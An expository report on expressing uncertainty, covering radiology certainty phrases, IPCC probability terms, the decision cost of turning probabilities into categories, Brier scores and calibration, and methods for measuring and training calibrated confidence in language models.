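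Training may have more effect on word choice. Zafar, Ahmad and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Diagnostic Confidence Imparted by Radiologists in Radiology Reports After Educational Interventions*, counted certainty phrases in reports from a hospital in Karachi before and after two teaching sessions. The samples were small, with 40 reports before the training and 50 after each session.

| Phrases per report | Before training | After first session | After second session |
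|---|---|---|---|
| High certainty, such as "consistent with" | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Intermediate, such as "may represent" | 1.30 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Low certainty, such as "unlikely" | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.06 |

In the study by Zafar and colleagues, high-certainty phrases rose from 28% to 46% of all certainty phrases, which the paper describes as a significant increase. The number of high-certainty phrases per report fell slightly, however. Their share rose because radiologists used less than half as many intermediate phrases as before. The radiologists seem to have dropped many of their hedges without replacing them with firmer phrases from the list.

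The study didn't compare the reports with patients' final diagnoses, so it can't show whether the radiologists were right to hedge less. Siriphiphatcharoen and colleagues reread indeterminate appendicitis reports and found that some hedging is only a matter of wording. But if a radiologist is 60% sure, writing "consistent with" makes the report clearer and less accurate.

Doctors generally like the idea of a lexicon. In the São Paulo survey, 86% of referring doctors and 68% of radiologists called a standard lexicon a great idea, and only two of the 106 respondents were against it. Horvat, Moraes and colleagues (2026), in *The LELEX initiative to enhance cancer imaging communication*, adapted the Sloan Kettering lexicon for Brazil with a panel of 27 specialists and other experts. The panel compared a free-text report with one on the same patient that followed a template and used the lexicon.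 More than 88% thought the second would be better for guiding clinical decisions.

This is weak evidence for the lexicon itself, because the second report also had a heading for each organ and a four-point summary, while the first had no summary. Hedvig Hricak, who helped develop the original lexicon, was also one of the project's leaders. The second report also used the lexicon inconsistently. It described a new lesion near the liver's bile ducts as "suspicious for metastasis" in the findings and "consistent with metastasis" in the summary. By the Sloan Kettering definitions, this raised the stated chance of cancer from about 75% to over 90%.

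Despite this support, standardized lexicons are still not widely used, according to *The rules of actionable reporting* (McCoubrie, 2026). In June 2026, a US task force again recommended more standardized reports as one way to communicate uncertainty (DeSimone, Deng and colleagues, *Diagnostic Uncertainty & Improving Diagnostic Certainty in Radiology*).

### Whether readers use published definitions

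The best evidence on how readers respond to definitions comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses seven standard terms in its reports and publishes a table defining them. "Virtually certain", for example, means a probability of 99% or more, according to a Fordham University article on the research. "Very likely" means more than 90%.

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the panel's 2007 report and say what probability each certainty phrase conveyed. Their answers differed significantly from the official definitions, even among people who had access to those definitions.

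In a note for a meeting of the panel, Budescu (2016) reports that people in every sample of a later international study took the statements to be less extreme than the scientists intended, with probabilities much closer to 50%. If a reader takes "very likely" to mean 70%, they will think there is a 30% chance that the event won't happen, when the scientists meant at most 10%. The same tendency makes small risks look larger, which in medicine could lead to unnecessary tests.

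That 2014 study also tested putting the numbers beside the words, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)". Budescu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to see the sentences either in this format or with the panel's table of definitions. Adding the numbers brought readers closer to the intended meaning and, according to Fordham University, increased agreement between countries and languages. Verma, Howgego and Padma report that two Indian IPCC authors disagreed over whether the panel should adopt this format.

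An experiment on the scale that US intelligence agencies use, in which "very likely" means 80 to 95%, had a similar result. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 people statements in one of four formats. One group saw the range in brackets after each phrase, another could click to open the full table, a third could see the range by moving the mouse over the phrase, and the last had no definitions. Answers matched the official meaning 66% of the time with brackets and 32% without definitions, and the other two formats did not substantially improve on having no definitions.

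People may ignore a table that defines certainty phrases because they don't think they need it. A doctor knows to look up an unfamiliar abbreviation, but everyone already has a meaning for "likely" and tends to assume others share it.

Sloan Kettering's reports resemble the less successful format in Budescu's study. They contain the definitions, but readers still have to match each phrase to its percentage. Writing "suspicious for metastasis (about 75%)" would probably work better. However, a cancer surgeon sees the same five phrases every week and may learn what they mean, while participants in these experiments saw the definitions only briefly. A patient reading a first report is much more like those participants.

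Another limitation of these experiments is that someone who has just read "greater than 90%" can answer correctly by repeating the number. The brackets clearly made people notice the definition, but a correct answer doesn't show that they would prepare differently for the event.

### What readers do with numbers and words

*Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) reports survey experiments with national security professionals. Decision makers who saw probabilities as numbers were less willing to support risky actions, and more open to gathering further information, than those who saw them in words. These results point against a common worry in that field that numbers make vague judgements look scientific and so encourage rash decisions.

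Greater caution isn't always better in medicine, because "gathering further information" often means another scan, and radiologists hope clearer reports will reduce excessive scanning. The participants also responded to hypothetical cases, so they might decide differently in real ones.

Friedman and colleagues found that the professionals they studied became more overconfident when they had to express their own probability estimates as numbers, especially if they were poor at estimating. So a number may help the person reading a report but make the judgement in it worse. This matters less for an AI system that already calculates a probability, since it doesn't have to turn a vague impression into a number, but the probability still has to be calibrated.

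In radiology, a few words can also greatly affect what happens next. Zafar and colleagues cite work by the radiologist Andrew Rosenkrantz in which the likelihood of follow-up imaging was 75% for "most likely a cyst, although tumor not excluded" and 2% for "benign cyst". But the first phrase expresses real doubt, and if the radiologist has that doubt, another scan may be the right response. A fair test of wording would keep the stated risk the same and change only the phrase.

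*Diagnostic Excellence, Imaging Stewardship, and Re-establishing the Value Proposition in Radiology* gives the example of a radiologist who sees a simple 4 cm cyst on a postmenopausal woman's ovary. The radiologist could write that "cancer cannot be excluded" or report O-RADS category 2, which means almost certainly benign, with a risk of important cancer below 0.5%. Both statements are true, but the median patient in Mityul's survey thought "cannot be excluded" meant a 26–50% chance of cancer, at least fifty times the risk in category 2.

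The case for numbers is that they mean the same thing to the writer and the reader. A surgeon who would operate if the chance of cancer were above 60% can act on "75%", but can act on "suspicious" only by knowing what probability the radiologist means by it. Numbers are also easier to audit than phrases like "may represent".

Defenders of words can reply that a radiologist often has no good basis for choosing 75% over 65%, and that giving a number hides this. Words can also explain the source of the doubt. If a report says that a lesion is probably a cyst, but that the patient moved during the scan and an ultrasound would settle it, the doctor knows what to do next. "80% cyst" is more precise but omits the reason for the doubt and the next step. McCoubrie prefers free text for this reason, written much as the radiologist would explain the case to a colleague. But each reader must then interpret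 the radiologist's own choice of words, and the surveys suggest that readers will often get it wrong.

A report can include both a phrase and a number. A radiologist could write "probably a cyst (about 80%)", then explain the doubt and suggest an ultrasound. The reader then doesn't have to guess what "probably" means, and also learns why the radiologist is unsure and what to do next, which a number alone can't convey. Budescu's results support adding the number, at least for understanding. If there is no reliable figure, a standard phrase with a wide range is more honest than a precise percentage.

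The recommendation may affect the doctor's decision more than either format. In the survey of seven academic centres, emergency doctors said a useful report should recommend a next step. McCoubrie notes that referring doctors fail to follow radiologists' recommendations in 20 to 50% of cases, and that they are more likely to follow firmly worded recommendations than conditional ones. Without a recommendation, two doctors who both understand the risk is 75% can still disagree about whether to do a biopsy.

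## What is lost when a probability becomes a category

Doctors who agree about a patient's risk can still have different thresholds for acting on it, because some worry more about missing a cancer and others about an unnecessary procedure. Replacing a probability with a category can affect a doctor's decision only if the doctor's threshold falls within the category's range. The same is true for people who use AI systems.

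### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an AI system gives an answer that has a probability p of being correct. The user can accept the answer or check it first. A check costs c and always catches an error, while acting on a wrong answer costs L. The answer is wrong with probability 1 − p, so accepting it has an expected cost of (1 − p)L. The user should check when

(1 − p)L > c, which is the same as p < 1 − c/L.

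If an error is 10 times as bad as having to do a check, the threshold is 0.90. If it is 50 times as bad, the threshold is 0.98. Real checks miss some errors, which makes them less worthwhile. If a check catches only 80% of errors, the first threshold drops from 0.90 to 0.875.

Meteorologists have used this kind of rule since the early twentieth century. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value* describes a user who can pay C to avoid a loss of L from bad weather. The user should pay whenever the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L. In studies it cites, this ratio is 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel to load on aircraft, and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. By the same rule, the 2% threshold for biopsy suits a woman for whom a missed cancer would be 50 times as bad as a biopsy.

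### What a label costs the user

Suppose a system labels some of its answers "high confidence". Half of them are correct with probability 0.85 and half with probability 0.97. The user knows that "high" answers are correct 91% of the time on average but can't tell which group an answer belongs to.

With c = 1 and L = 10, a user who sees the probabilities checks the 0.85 answers, at a loss of 1 each, and accepts the 0.97 answers, at an expected loss of 0.30 each. The average loss is 0.65. A user who sees only the label accepts every answer, because the expected loss from accepting one is 0.09 × 10 = 0.90, which is less than the loss from checking it. Over 1,000 answers, showing only the label adds an expected loss equal to that of 250 extra checks.

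Users with other costs may lose less, or nothing.

| Cost of an error (L) | Threshold | Average cost with probabilities | Average cost with the label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Under either format, the user accepts every answer when L = 5 and checks every answer when L = 50, so the extra detail makes no difference. When L = 20, the label leads the user to check every answer, including the 0.97 answers that would have been safe enough to accept. This is the opposite of the mistake it causes when L = 10.

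If the developer splits the "high" category at 0.90, the loss disappears for all of these users, since each new category contains only one probability. Real systems produce a spread of probabilities, so the position of the boundary matters more. Suppose the answers are spread evenly between 0.80 and 1.00 and the user has L = 20, so the threshold is 0.95. The average cost is 0.875 with exact probabilities and 1.00 with a single label. Splitting the category at 0.90 doesn't help this user, because answers in the upper half are correct 95% of the time on average, which makes accepting one cost the same as checking it. Splitting at 0.95 lowers the average cost to 0.875, the same as with exact probabilities, because a user who had the exact probabilities would also check every answer below 0.95 and accept every answer above it.

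A single boundary can't suit every user. A yes/no rain forecast is in effect a scale with two categories, and Richardson calculated who benefited from one issued five days ahead by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Users with a cost ratio near 0.3 got up to 40% of the saving that perfect forecasts would have given them, while those with a ratio below 0.2 or above 0.6 got nothing. Probability forecasts helped a much wider range of users, partly because they came from running the weather model many times instead of once. But when Richardson turned the same probabilities into yes/no forecasts, with a cut-off of 20%, 50% or 80%, each cut-off suited only some users.

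### The Brier score

Researchers often don't know how much harm errors do to the people who use a forecast, or how much effort checks take them, so they measure accuracy instead. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. An answer with a stated probability of 0.85 scores (1 − 0.85)² = 0.0225 if it is correct and 0.85² = 0.7225 if it is wrong.

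If the true probability is p and the system reports some other number m, the expected score is

p(1 − m)² + (1 − p)m² = p(1 − p) + (m − p)².

The term p(1 − p) is present even when the system reports p itself, because the outcome is uncertain. Reporting m instead adds (m − p)². If m is the average probability in the category, this extra term averages to the variance of the probabilities within the category. In the example, 0.85 and 0.97 are both 0.06 from their mean of 0.91, so the variance is 0.06² = 0.0036, and the expected Brier score rises from 0.0783 to 0.0819.

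Baranovski (2026), in *One Curve, Different Weights*, uses a standard decomposition of the score that leads to the same result:

Brier score = E[(p − r)²] − Var(r) + Var(Y).

Here p is the reported probability, r is how often the event happens when the system makes that report, and Y is the outcome. The score improves when r varies more between reports, meaning the reports better separate likely events from unlikely ones. Merging reports into one category removes the variation in r among them.

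A reader who knows only a category's range may assume its midpoint, which adds a further error equal to the square of the gap between the midpoint and the mean. If a scale divides all probabilities into three equal parts, an event with a 99% probability falls in the top part, whose midpoint is 83.3%. Using that midpoint instead of 99% raises the expected score from 0.0099 to 0.0344.

More categories reduce the loss quickly. If calibrated probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, those within a category of width w have a variance of w²/12, so doubling the number of equal categories cuts the loss to a quarter. The Brier score is 12.5% worse with two such categories than with exact probabilities, 5.6% worse with three, and 1.0% worse with seven.

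### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

*The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured the loss with real forecasts. The forecasts came from the Good Judgment Project, which took part in forecasting tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency from 2011 to 2015. 1,832 volunteers made 888,328 forecasts on 380 yes/no questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a given date.

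Friedman and colleagues rounded each percentage the volunteers gave to the midpoint of a category and recalculated the Brier scores. They based the scales on language that intelligence analysts use. Phrases such as "we judge" imply only that a statement is probably true, which amounts to two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence make three. The official US intelligence scale has seven steps, with narrow ones at the ends for probabilities of 5% or less and 95% or more.

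The table gives the average rise in the Brier score per question, with the median in brackets. The "superforecasters" were the top 2% of performers each year.

| Scale | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 31.4% (22.1%) | 15.0% (9.9%) | 48.6% (30.1%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |
| Three categories | 11.8% (7.3%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 236.1% (54.7%) |
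| Seven equal categories | 1.9% (1.2%) | 0.5% (0.2%) | 3.3% (2.4%) | 40.4% (10.2%) |
| Official seven-step scale | 0.7% (0.9%) | 0.5% (0.6%) | 0.8% (0.9%) | 6.1% (1.7%) |

Converting probabilities to two or three categories reduced accuracy a good deal for every group, while converting them to the official seven-step scale reduced it very little for most people. The best forecasters lost the most accuracy because their probabilities contained more information.

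The averages for superforecasters exaggerate the typical effect of rounding. If someone gives 98% to an event that then happens, the score is 0.0004. Rounding to 75%, the midpoint of the upper half, raises the score by more than 15,000%, to 0.0625. A few questions like this can pull the average up far, so the medians are a better guide. Even so, rounding to two categories more than doubled the superforecasters' score on the median question.

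Where the boundaries fall can matter as much as how many there are. Seven equal categories damaged superforecasters' forecasts far more than the official seven steps did. The highest of the equal categories runs from about 86% to 100%, so a forecast of 99% becomes 93%, compared with about 97% on the official scale. An AI system that is usually more than 90% sure of its answers would need most of its boundaries above 90%.

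Rounding to midpoints could exaggerate the loss, since a reader who knew a category's track record would use its average instead. Friedman and colleagues tried rounding to the average forecast in each category and got similar results. Readers of real reports often don't take a phrase to mean its official midpoint, and the method leaves out the loss this causes. Nobody in the study had to choose a phrase, and having to choose one might change how people form their judgements. Friedman and colleagues reply that an analyst has to place a judgement on the number line before choosing the right phrase from an official scale.

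They also looked for the coarsest scale that each person could use without a detectable loss. For superforecasters, this scale had 11.3 categories on average. The project gave a random group of participants an hour of training in probability, which was associated with a finer scale. Education and numeracy made no clear difference. These figures depend partly on how many forecasts each person made, since a small loss is easier to detect with more data.

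### Why a worse score may not mean a worse decision

In the example with the "high" label, the Brier score worsened by less than 5%, but costs rose by 38% for the user with L = 10 and didn't rise for the user with L = 50. Likewise, we can't tell from the 31.4% rise for two categories in the forecasting study how much any particular decision maker would have lost.

The two kinds of loss are connected because the Brier score is proportional to the average cost over all possible cost ratios (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025, *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*). Suppose an error costs $1 and users' checking costs are spread evenly from $0 to $1. The "high" label then costs the average user $0.0018, which is numerically exactly half of the 0.0036 rise in the Brier score. But the whole loss falls on the 12% of users whose checks cost between $0.03 and $0.15.

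Baranovski notes that the Brier score gives a threshold of 90% as much weight as one of 5%, even if the decision maker only ever uses one of them. Medical statisticians have criticised the score for this, since a doctor deciding on a lymph node biopsy might consider thresholds of 5 to 20% but never 90%. Flores and colleagues respond with a version that covers only a plausible range of thresholds. If every user in the example had a checking cost between 0.05 and 0.20, the average loss from the label would be 0.0113, about six times as high as before.

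Richardson gives an example in which the usual average hides a large benefit to some users. Five-day forecasts of heavy rain, which fell on about 2% of days, scored only 0.06 on a scale where 0 means no better than quoting the long-run average and 1 means perfect. Yet some users with low cost ratios could have got around 60% of the benefit of perfect forecasts.

A developer who doesn't know how harmful each kind of error is to users can plot the expected loss at each threshold instead of averaging it. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) describes this graph, called the Brier curve; the area under it is the Brier score. Plotting one curve for the exact probabilities and another for the categories would show which users are worse off with the categories and by how much.

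### The objection that the precision is false

These calculations assume that the probabilities are calibrated. If they aren't, a number such as 0.87 may imply more precision than the system can achieve. Intelligence analysts make the same complaint about human estimates. Friedman and colleagues quote a textbook by Mark Lowenthal, who asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". They also quote the US National Intelligence Council, which said that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend".

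Poor calibration can make a label better than a number. Suppose that the system still reports 0.85 for half of its "high" answers and 0.97 for the rest, but both groups are correct 91% of the time. With L = 10, a user who trusts the numbers checks the answers marked 0.85, for a loss of 1 each, and accepts the others, for an expected loss of 0.90 each. The average loss is 0.95, slightly more than the 0.90 for a user who sees only the label and accepts every answer. If both groups are correct only 80% of the time, the user who trusts the numbers has an average loss of 1.50. A user who knows the true record of "high" answers checks them all, for a loss of 1.00 each.

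The label is better in these cases only because the user knows how often "high" answers have been correct. The developer could use the same record to correct the numbers, and Richardson recommends relabelling unreliable probabilities in this way. If both groups were relabelled as 0.91, users would do equally well with the numbers or the label. Without such a record, if an overconfident system uses its own scores to decide what counts as "high (80 to 100%)", the stated range will be wrong too.

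Rounding can still crudely correct overconfidence, because it pulls extreme forecasts towards the middle. When Friedman and colleagues rounded forecasts to seven equal categories, those below about 14% or above about 86% became 0.5% more accurate on the median question for forecasters as a whole, although their average accuracy fell. For superforecasters, the same rounding worsened the score for such forecasts by 32% on the median question. A correction based on past results could help overconfident forecasters without making justified extreme forecasts less accurate.

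Even a well-calibrated number can hide differences between cases. A system that reports the average, 0.91, for every answer in the original example loses the same information as the label. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) calls the variation of the true probabilities around such an average "grouping loss".

### How much precision anyone can check

Recent theory gives a better reason for rounding. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, Gopalan and Hu (2025) explain why calibration is useful for decisions. If probabilities are calibrated and users have no other information, they can't do better than to act as if the probabilities were true, whatever they lose by a wrong decision. This also applies to a calibrated category average. The user with L = 10 who accepts every "high" answer is therefore making the best use of the label, even though the separate probabilities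 would allow a better decision.

Users can lose out by acting on probabilities that aren't calibrated. The calibration decision loss is the most that any user could lose this way if payoffs range from 0 to 1. Gopalan and Hu relate it to the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. The loss is at least the square of this error and at most twice the error. With an average gap of 0.05, the loss could be anywhere from 0.0025 to 0.10.

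That gap is hard to measure. If a system reports 0.8731 only once, nobody can find out how often answers with that probability are correct. In *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) prove that no method can guarantee a low expected calibration error for every possible source of data unless it mostly reports a limited set of values. They point out that a doctor rarely needs to distinguish a 73% risk from a 74% risk, but does need to know whether the risk is above a threshold for immediate attention, such as 80%.

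They therefore propose to test calibration over ranges of probabilities. For the cases in each range, they add up the differences between outcomes and stated probabilities, then divide by the total number of cases. The largest result for any range, ignoring its sign, is the "cutoff calibration error". If it is small, people who act above a threshold can't gain much from adjusting the probabilities, provided that the adjustment keeps them in the same order. The proven guarantee requires about 200,000 cases to be 95% sure that an estimate is within 0.05 of the true value, although most estimates should be much closer than this worst-case bound.

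Rossellini and colleagues defend the condition about order by saying that nobody would carry an umbrella only when the chance of rain is between 20% and 50%. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026) object to the condition in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*. A model's 0.9 answers might be correct less often than its 0.8 answers, and no order-preserving adjustment would fix that. In their experiments, the cutoff error stopped tracking users' losses when the best adjustment changed the order.

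They also prove that no measure of calibration can both limit the losses of users who act on the exact probability and shrink to zero, as the sample grows, for a perfectly calibrated system. Users can avoid this conflict by rounding the probability before they act on it. An older method gets the best balance between rounding error and sampling error when the number of categories is roughly the cube root of the number of test cases. Ignoring constants, 1,000 cases would support about 10 categories and a million about 100. The new measure that Bairaktari and colleagues propose allows a finer scale for well-calibrated systems, with the number of categories closer to the square root of the number of cases.

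There is a good statistical case for rounding, but not for a fixed list of five or seven words. The right number of categories grows with the evidence, and the boundaries that suit a statistical test may not suit the user's decision. It is also safer to report 0.87 and let the user round it further, because someone who sees only "high" can't recover the original number.

### Giving both the category and the number

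Friedman and colleagues recommend using numbers alongside words, instead of in place of them. In their example, US military chiefs privately gave the 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba about a 30% chance of success. The chiefs' written report to President Kennedy called this "a fair chance", which he took to mean the odds were good.

In the worked example, an AI system could report "high (0.85)" or "high (0.97)". A user with L = 10 would then know which answers to check, and the average cost would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. Users with L = 5 or L = 50 could ignore the number.

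The category is still useful to people who don't know what an error would cost them. The calculations so far assume that users know their own thresholds. Suppose an error costs a user 10 but the user guesses 5. With only the probabilities, this user accepts everything, at an average cost of 0.90. If a category comes with advice to check anything with a probability below 0.90, and the user follows it, the average cost is 0.65. However, the advice depends on the developer's estimate of the cost of an error, and it would be wrong for someone whose errors do cost 5.

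A report with both a category and a probability therefore gives the user a default and a way to depart from it. The probability should have no more digits than the developer's test data can support. If the developer has tested only the category, the system could instead report how often answers in that category have been correct, for example "high: 91% of these answers have been correct". That figure wouldn't help the user with L = 10 separate the 0.85 answers from the 0.97 answers, but the developer would have checked it.

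## How a model's confidence becomes a category that can be checked

Suppose a developer wants software to mark some of its answers "high confidence" and promises that at most 2% of those answers are wrong. The developer first has to decide what counts as a wrong answer, then get a confidence score for each answer. The developer then corrects the scores using cases with known answers, divides them into categories and labels each category. A mistake at any step can make the promise false, so someone has to check the finished category against new cases.

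### Defining the event

A confidence of 0.9 is useful only if everyone agrees on which outcome it refers to. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis that it had at least a 50% chance of settling, and to give a probability for each. Eight already had solutions, and three others weren't clear true-or-false questions. The model correctly answered two more as written, but only because the wording left out a condition that the original problem needed.

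The model solved 13 of the original 100 problems, or 9 of the 87 that remained after these exclusions. Both figures also depend on the amount of effort. The model chose problems it predicted it would settle in one or two sessions, but the attempts lasted nearly three weeks, with several copies working in parallel. A forecast of success should therefore specify a time limit as well as define success.

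The rule for marking answers matters too. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on questions about financial documents. The marking program checked whether a response contained the expected answer, and auditors later found that several of the study's conclusions depended on this rule. They also checked the 41 questions against the documents on which the questions were based and found two defective.

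### Getting a score

A language model calculates a probability for each word or part of a word that it writes, and a developer with access to these probabilities can combine them into a score with very little extra computation. But the probabilities measure how predictable the wording is, not how likely the answer is to be true. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) points out that a model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so the words are very predictable by the time it writes the answer.

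In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) compared two ways of getting a model's confidence, using a puzzle where a person describes a piece and the model has to pick it out. The model's output probabilities averaged 0.97, but only 53% of its choices were right. When the researchers instead asked the model to divide its belief among the possible pieces, the expected calibration error fell from 0.44 to 0.15.

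Another method is to ask the same question several times and count how many of the answers agree. If nine out of ten agree, the score is 0.9. This works without access to the model's internals. However, it takes several times as much computing, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gets a perfect score.

The easiest method is to ask the model how confident it is. The idea goes back to Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), who trained GPT-3 to express calibrated uncertainty in words, according to *Not One Belief* (2026). The number a model gives can depend heavily on how the developer words the request. In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026), a small model correctly answered 22% of questions about images in dense fog. Its average confidence was 0.90, 0.73 and 0.96 under three wordings of the request. The highest figure came from the wording that told the model to give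 a low number if the image was unclear.

Models also use only a small part of the scale. *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026) found that each of six models gave one of its three most common numbers in at least 78% of answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. So a developer who asks for a percentage may get only three or four usable levels, whatever categories those percentages are later sorted into. A scale from 0 to 20 separated right answers from wrong ones better than either 0 to 5 or 0 to 100.

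A model may contain better information about its accuracy than its stated confidence conveys. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) found that researchers could read a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy from a model's internal activity, but that this signal was almost unrelated to the one behind its stated confidence. Adjusting the confidence signal to match the accuracy signal reduced the calibration error, but this requires access to the model's internals.

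A confidence score can be well calibrated without depending on the answer. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated a score that reflected only how hard each question was, and its calibration error was just 0.01. When they tested ten real methods on 11 models, most scores held steady when the prompt was reworded, but they also changed little when the answer's meaning changed. A user who gets two contradictory answers to one question could therefore see "high confidence" on both.

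### How well current models' stated confidence matches their accuracy

The table compares average stated confidence with accuracy on three tasks. The conjectures come from Khaitan and colleagues, the charts from a quiz in Sánchez's study, and the author-naming results from *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), in which models tried to identify who wrote a text.

| Task | Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy |
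|---|---|---|---|
| Settling open conjectures | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra | 61.7% | 10.3% |
| Reading charts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.9% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts | Claude Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% |
| Reading charts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% |
| Naming an author | Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Naming an author | GPT-6.1 Sol | 13.9% | 10.9% |
| Naming an author | Gemini 4 Carbon | 23.0% | 16.7% |
| Naming an author | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43% | 5% |

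GPT-5.6 Sol estimated its accuracy on charts almost exactly, while the Ultra version was 51 percentage points too confident about conjectures. The conjectures were a harder test because the model had to forecast its success before starting work. It also chose the problems itself, which made it more likely to pick ones whose difficulty it had underestimated.

A fixed cut-off can produce very different categories for different models. In *EarthRecord* (2026), which tests models on questions about satellite images, Gemini 3 Flash reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 89.1% of its runs and was right in 84.9% of those. GPT-6 Astra did so in 45.4% of its runs and was right in 98.9% of those. Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 1.9% of its runs and was right every time. If a developer labelled 0.9 or more "high confidence", about 15% of the first model's high-confidence answers would be wrong, compared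 with about 1% of the second's, and users would rarely see the label with the third.

Newer models aren't always better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, at 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access (0.105). Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and reporting 25% confidence each time. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newest Google models in the test, had the worst score, 0.367.

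### Training models to report calibrated confidence

Developers often train models to reason by rewarding them only for correct answers. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and a confident wrong answer is penalized no more than a hesitant one. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tracked a small model, Qwen3-8B, through this kind of training. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and it became more overconfident.

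Damani and colleagues add a penalty based on the Brier score. If the model reports confidence q, a correct answer scores 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong answer scores −q². For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, reporting q = 1 scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20 on average, and reporting q = 0.6 scores 0.6 − 0.24 = 0.36. A model that reports its true chance p of being right scores p − p(1 − p) = p² on average, so it does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting that answer's true chance.

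The penalty must have a limit. Under a logarithmic penalty, which has none, a model that accurately reports a 50% chance of being right scores 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could get a higher score, 0, by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence in it.

Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. Its calibration error on such questions was 0.03, compared with 0.37 after ordinary training, while accuracy was nearly the same (62.1% and 63.0%). On six other sets of questions, the error was 0.21, lower than the 0.46 after ordinary training but still large.

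The penalty sometimes lowers accuracy in practice, although in theory it should not. In *RL-ARC*, Lee and Lee (2026) found that it lowered one model's accuracy on mathematics from 59.5% to 52.1%. The proof describes a model that has already reached the best possible reward. Ma and colleagues show that before an overconfident model reaches that point, the changes that improve its accuracy conflict with those that improve its calibration. They therefore reward the reasoning and the stated confidence separately. This cut Qwen3-8B's calibration error from 0.435 to 0.128, with accuracy as high as after ordinary training.

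Lee and Lee instead ask the model to rate its reasoning as well as its answer, and penalize high ratings for reasoning that led to a wrong answer. For one model, this gave a calibration error of 0.16 on unfamiliar tasks, compared with 0.20 for the method of Damani and colleagues. The model had become less overconfident overall, but its ratings barely separated right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of 0.54 where chance is 0.5. Sorting the ratings into categories can't add information about which answers are wrong.

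### Recalibrating the scores and cutting them into categories

If answers with higher scores are generally more likely to be right, a developer can correct the scores' values afterwards. The simplest method, histogram binning, groups past cases by score and replaces the scores in each group with the share of its answers that were right.

| Stated probability | Conjectures | Average stated probability | Solved |
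|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 2 (5%) |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 1 (5%) |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 3 (18%) |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 3 (38%) |
| 90% or more | 1 | 90.0% | 0 |

The first two groups have the same success rate, so they could become one category, with a 5% chance of success. The next group would have an 18% chance. The last two are too small to be separate categories, but they could be combined into one with 3 successes in 9 attempts, or 33%. A mathematician could use these three categories to decide where to begin, although the original percentages were useless as forecasts. But with only 9 cases, the true rate in the top category could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 70%. The developer would also need fresh problems to test the new figures, because they were calculated from these cases.

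Platt scaling, another common method, fits a smooth curve to all the cases. It needs fewer cases than binning but assumes that the errors follow a simple pattern. Both methods assume that future questions will resemble past ones. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that calibration depended more on the dataset than on the model. On one of five types of false statement, GPT-6 Luna's accuracy stayed below 50% whether it reported a confidence of 0.55 or 0.95. A single correction for all five types would leave the model badly overconfident on this one.

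Dividing the corrected scores into categories means that small variations in a score near a boundary can change its category. Suppose that "high" begins at 0.90 and that a model's score for the same question varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 0.03. An answer that averages 0.97 will fall below the boundary in about 1% of runs. One that averages 0.91 will do so in 37% of runs, and two runs will put it in different categories almost half the time. Averaging nine runs would reduce that 37% to 16%, but it wouldn't remove an error caused by the wording of the question.

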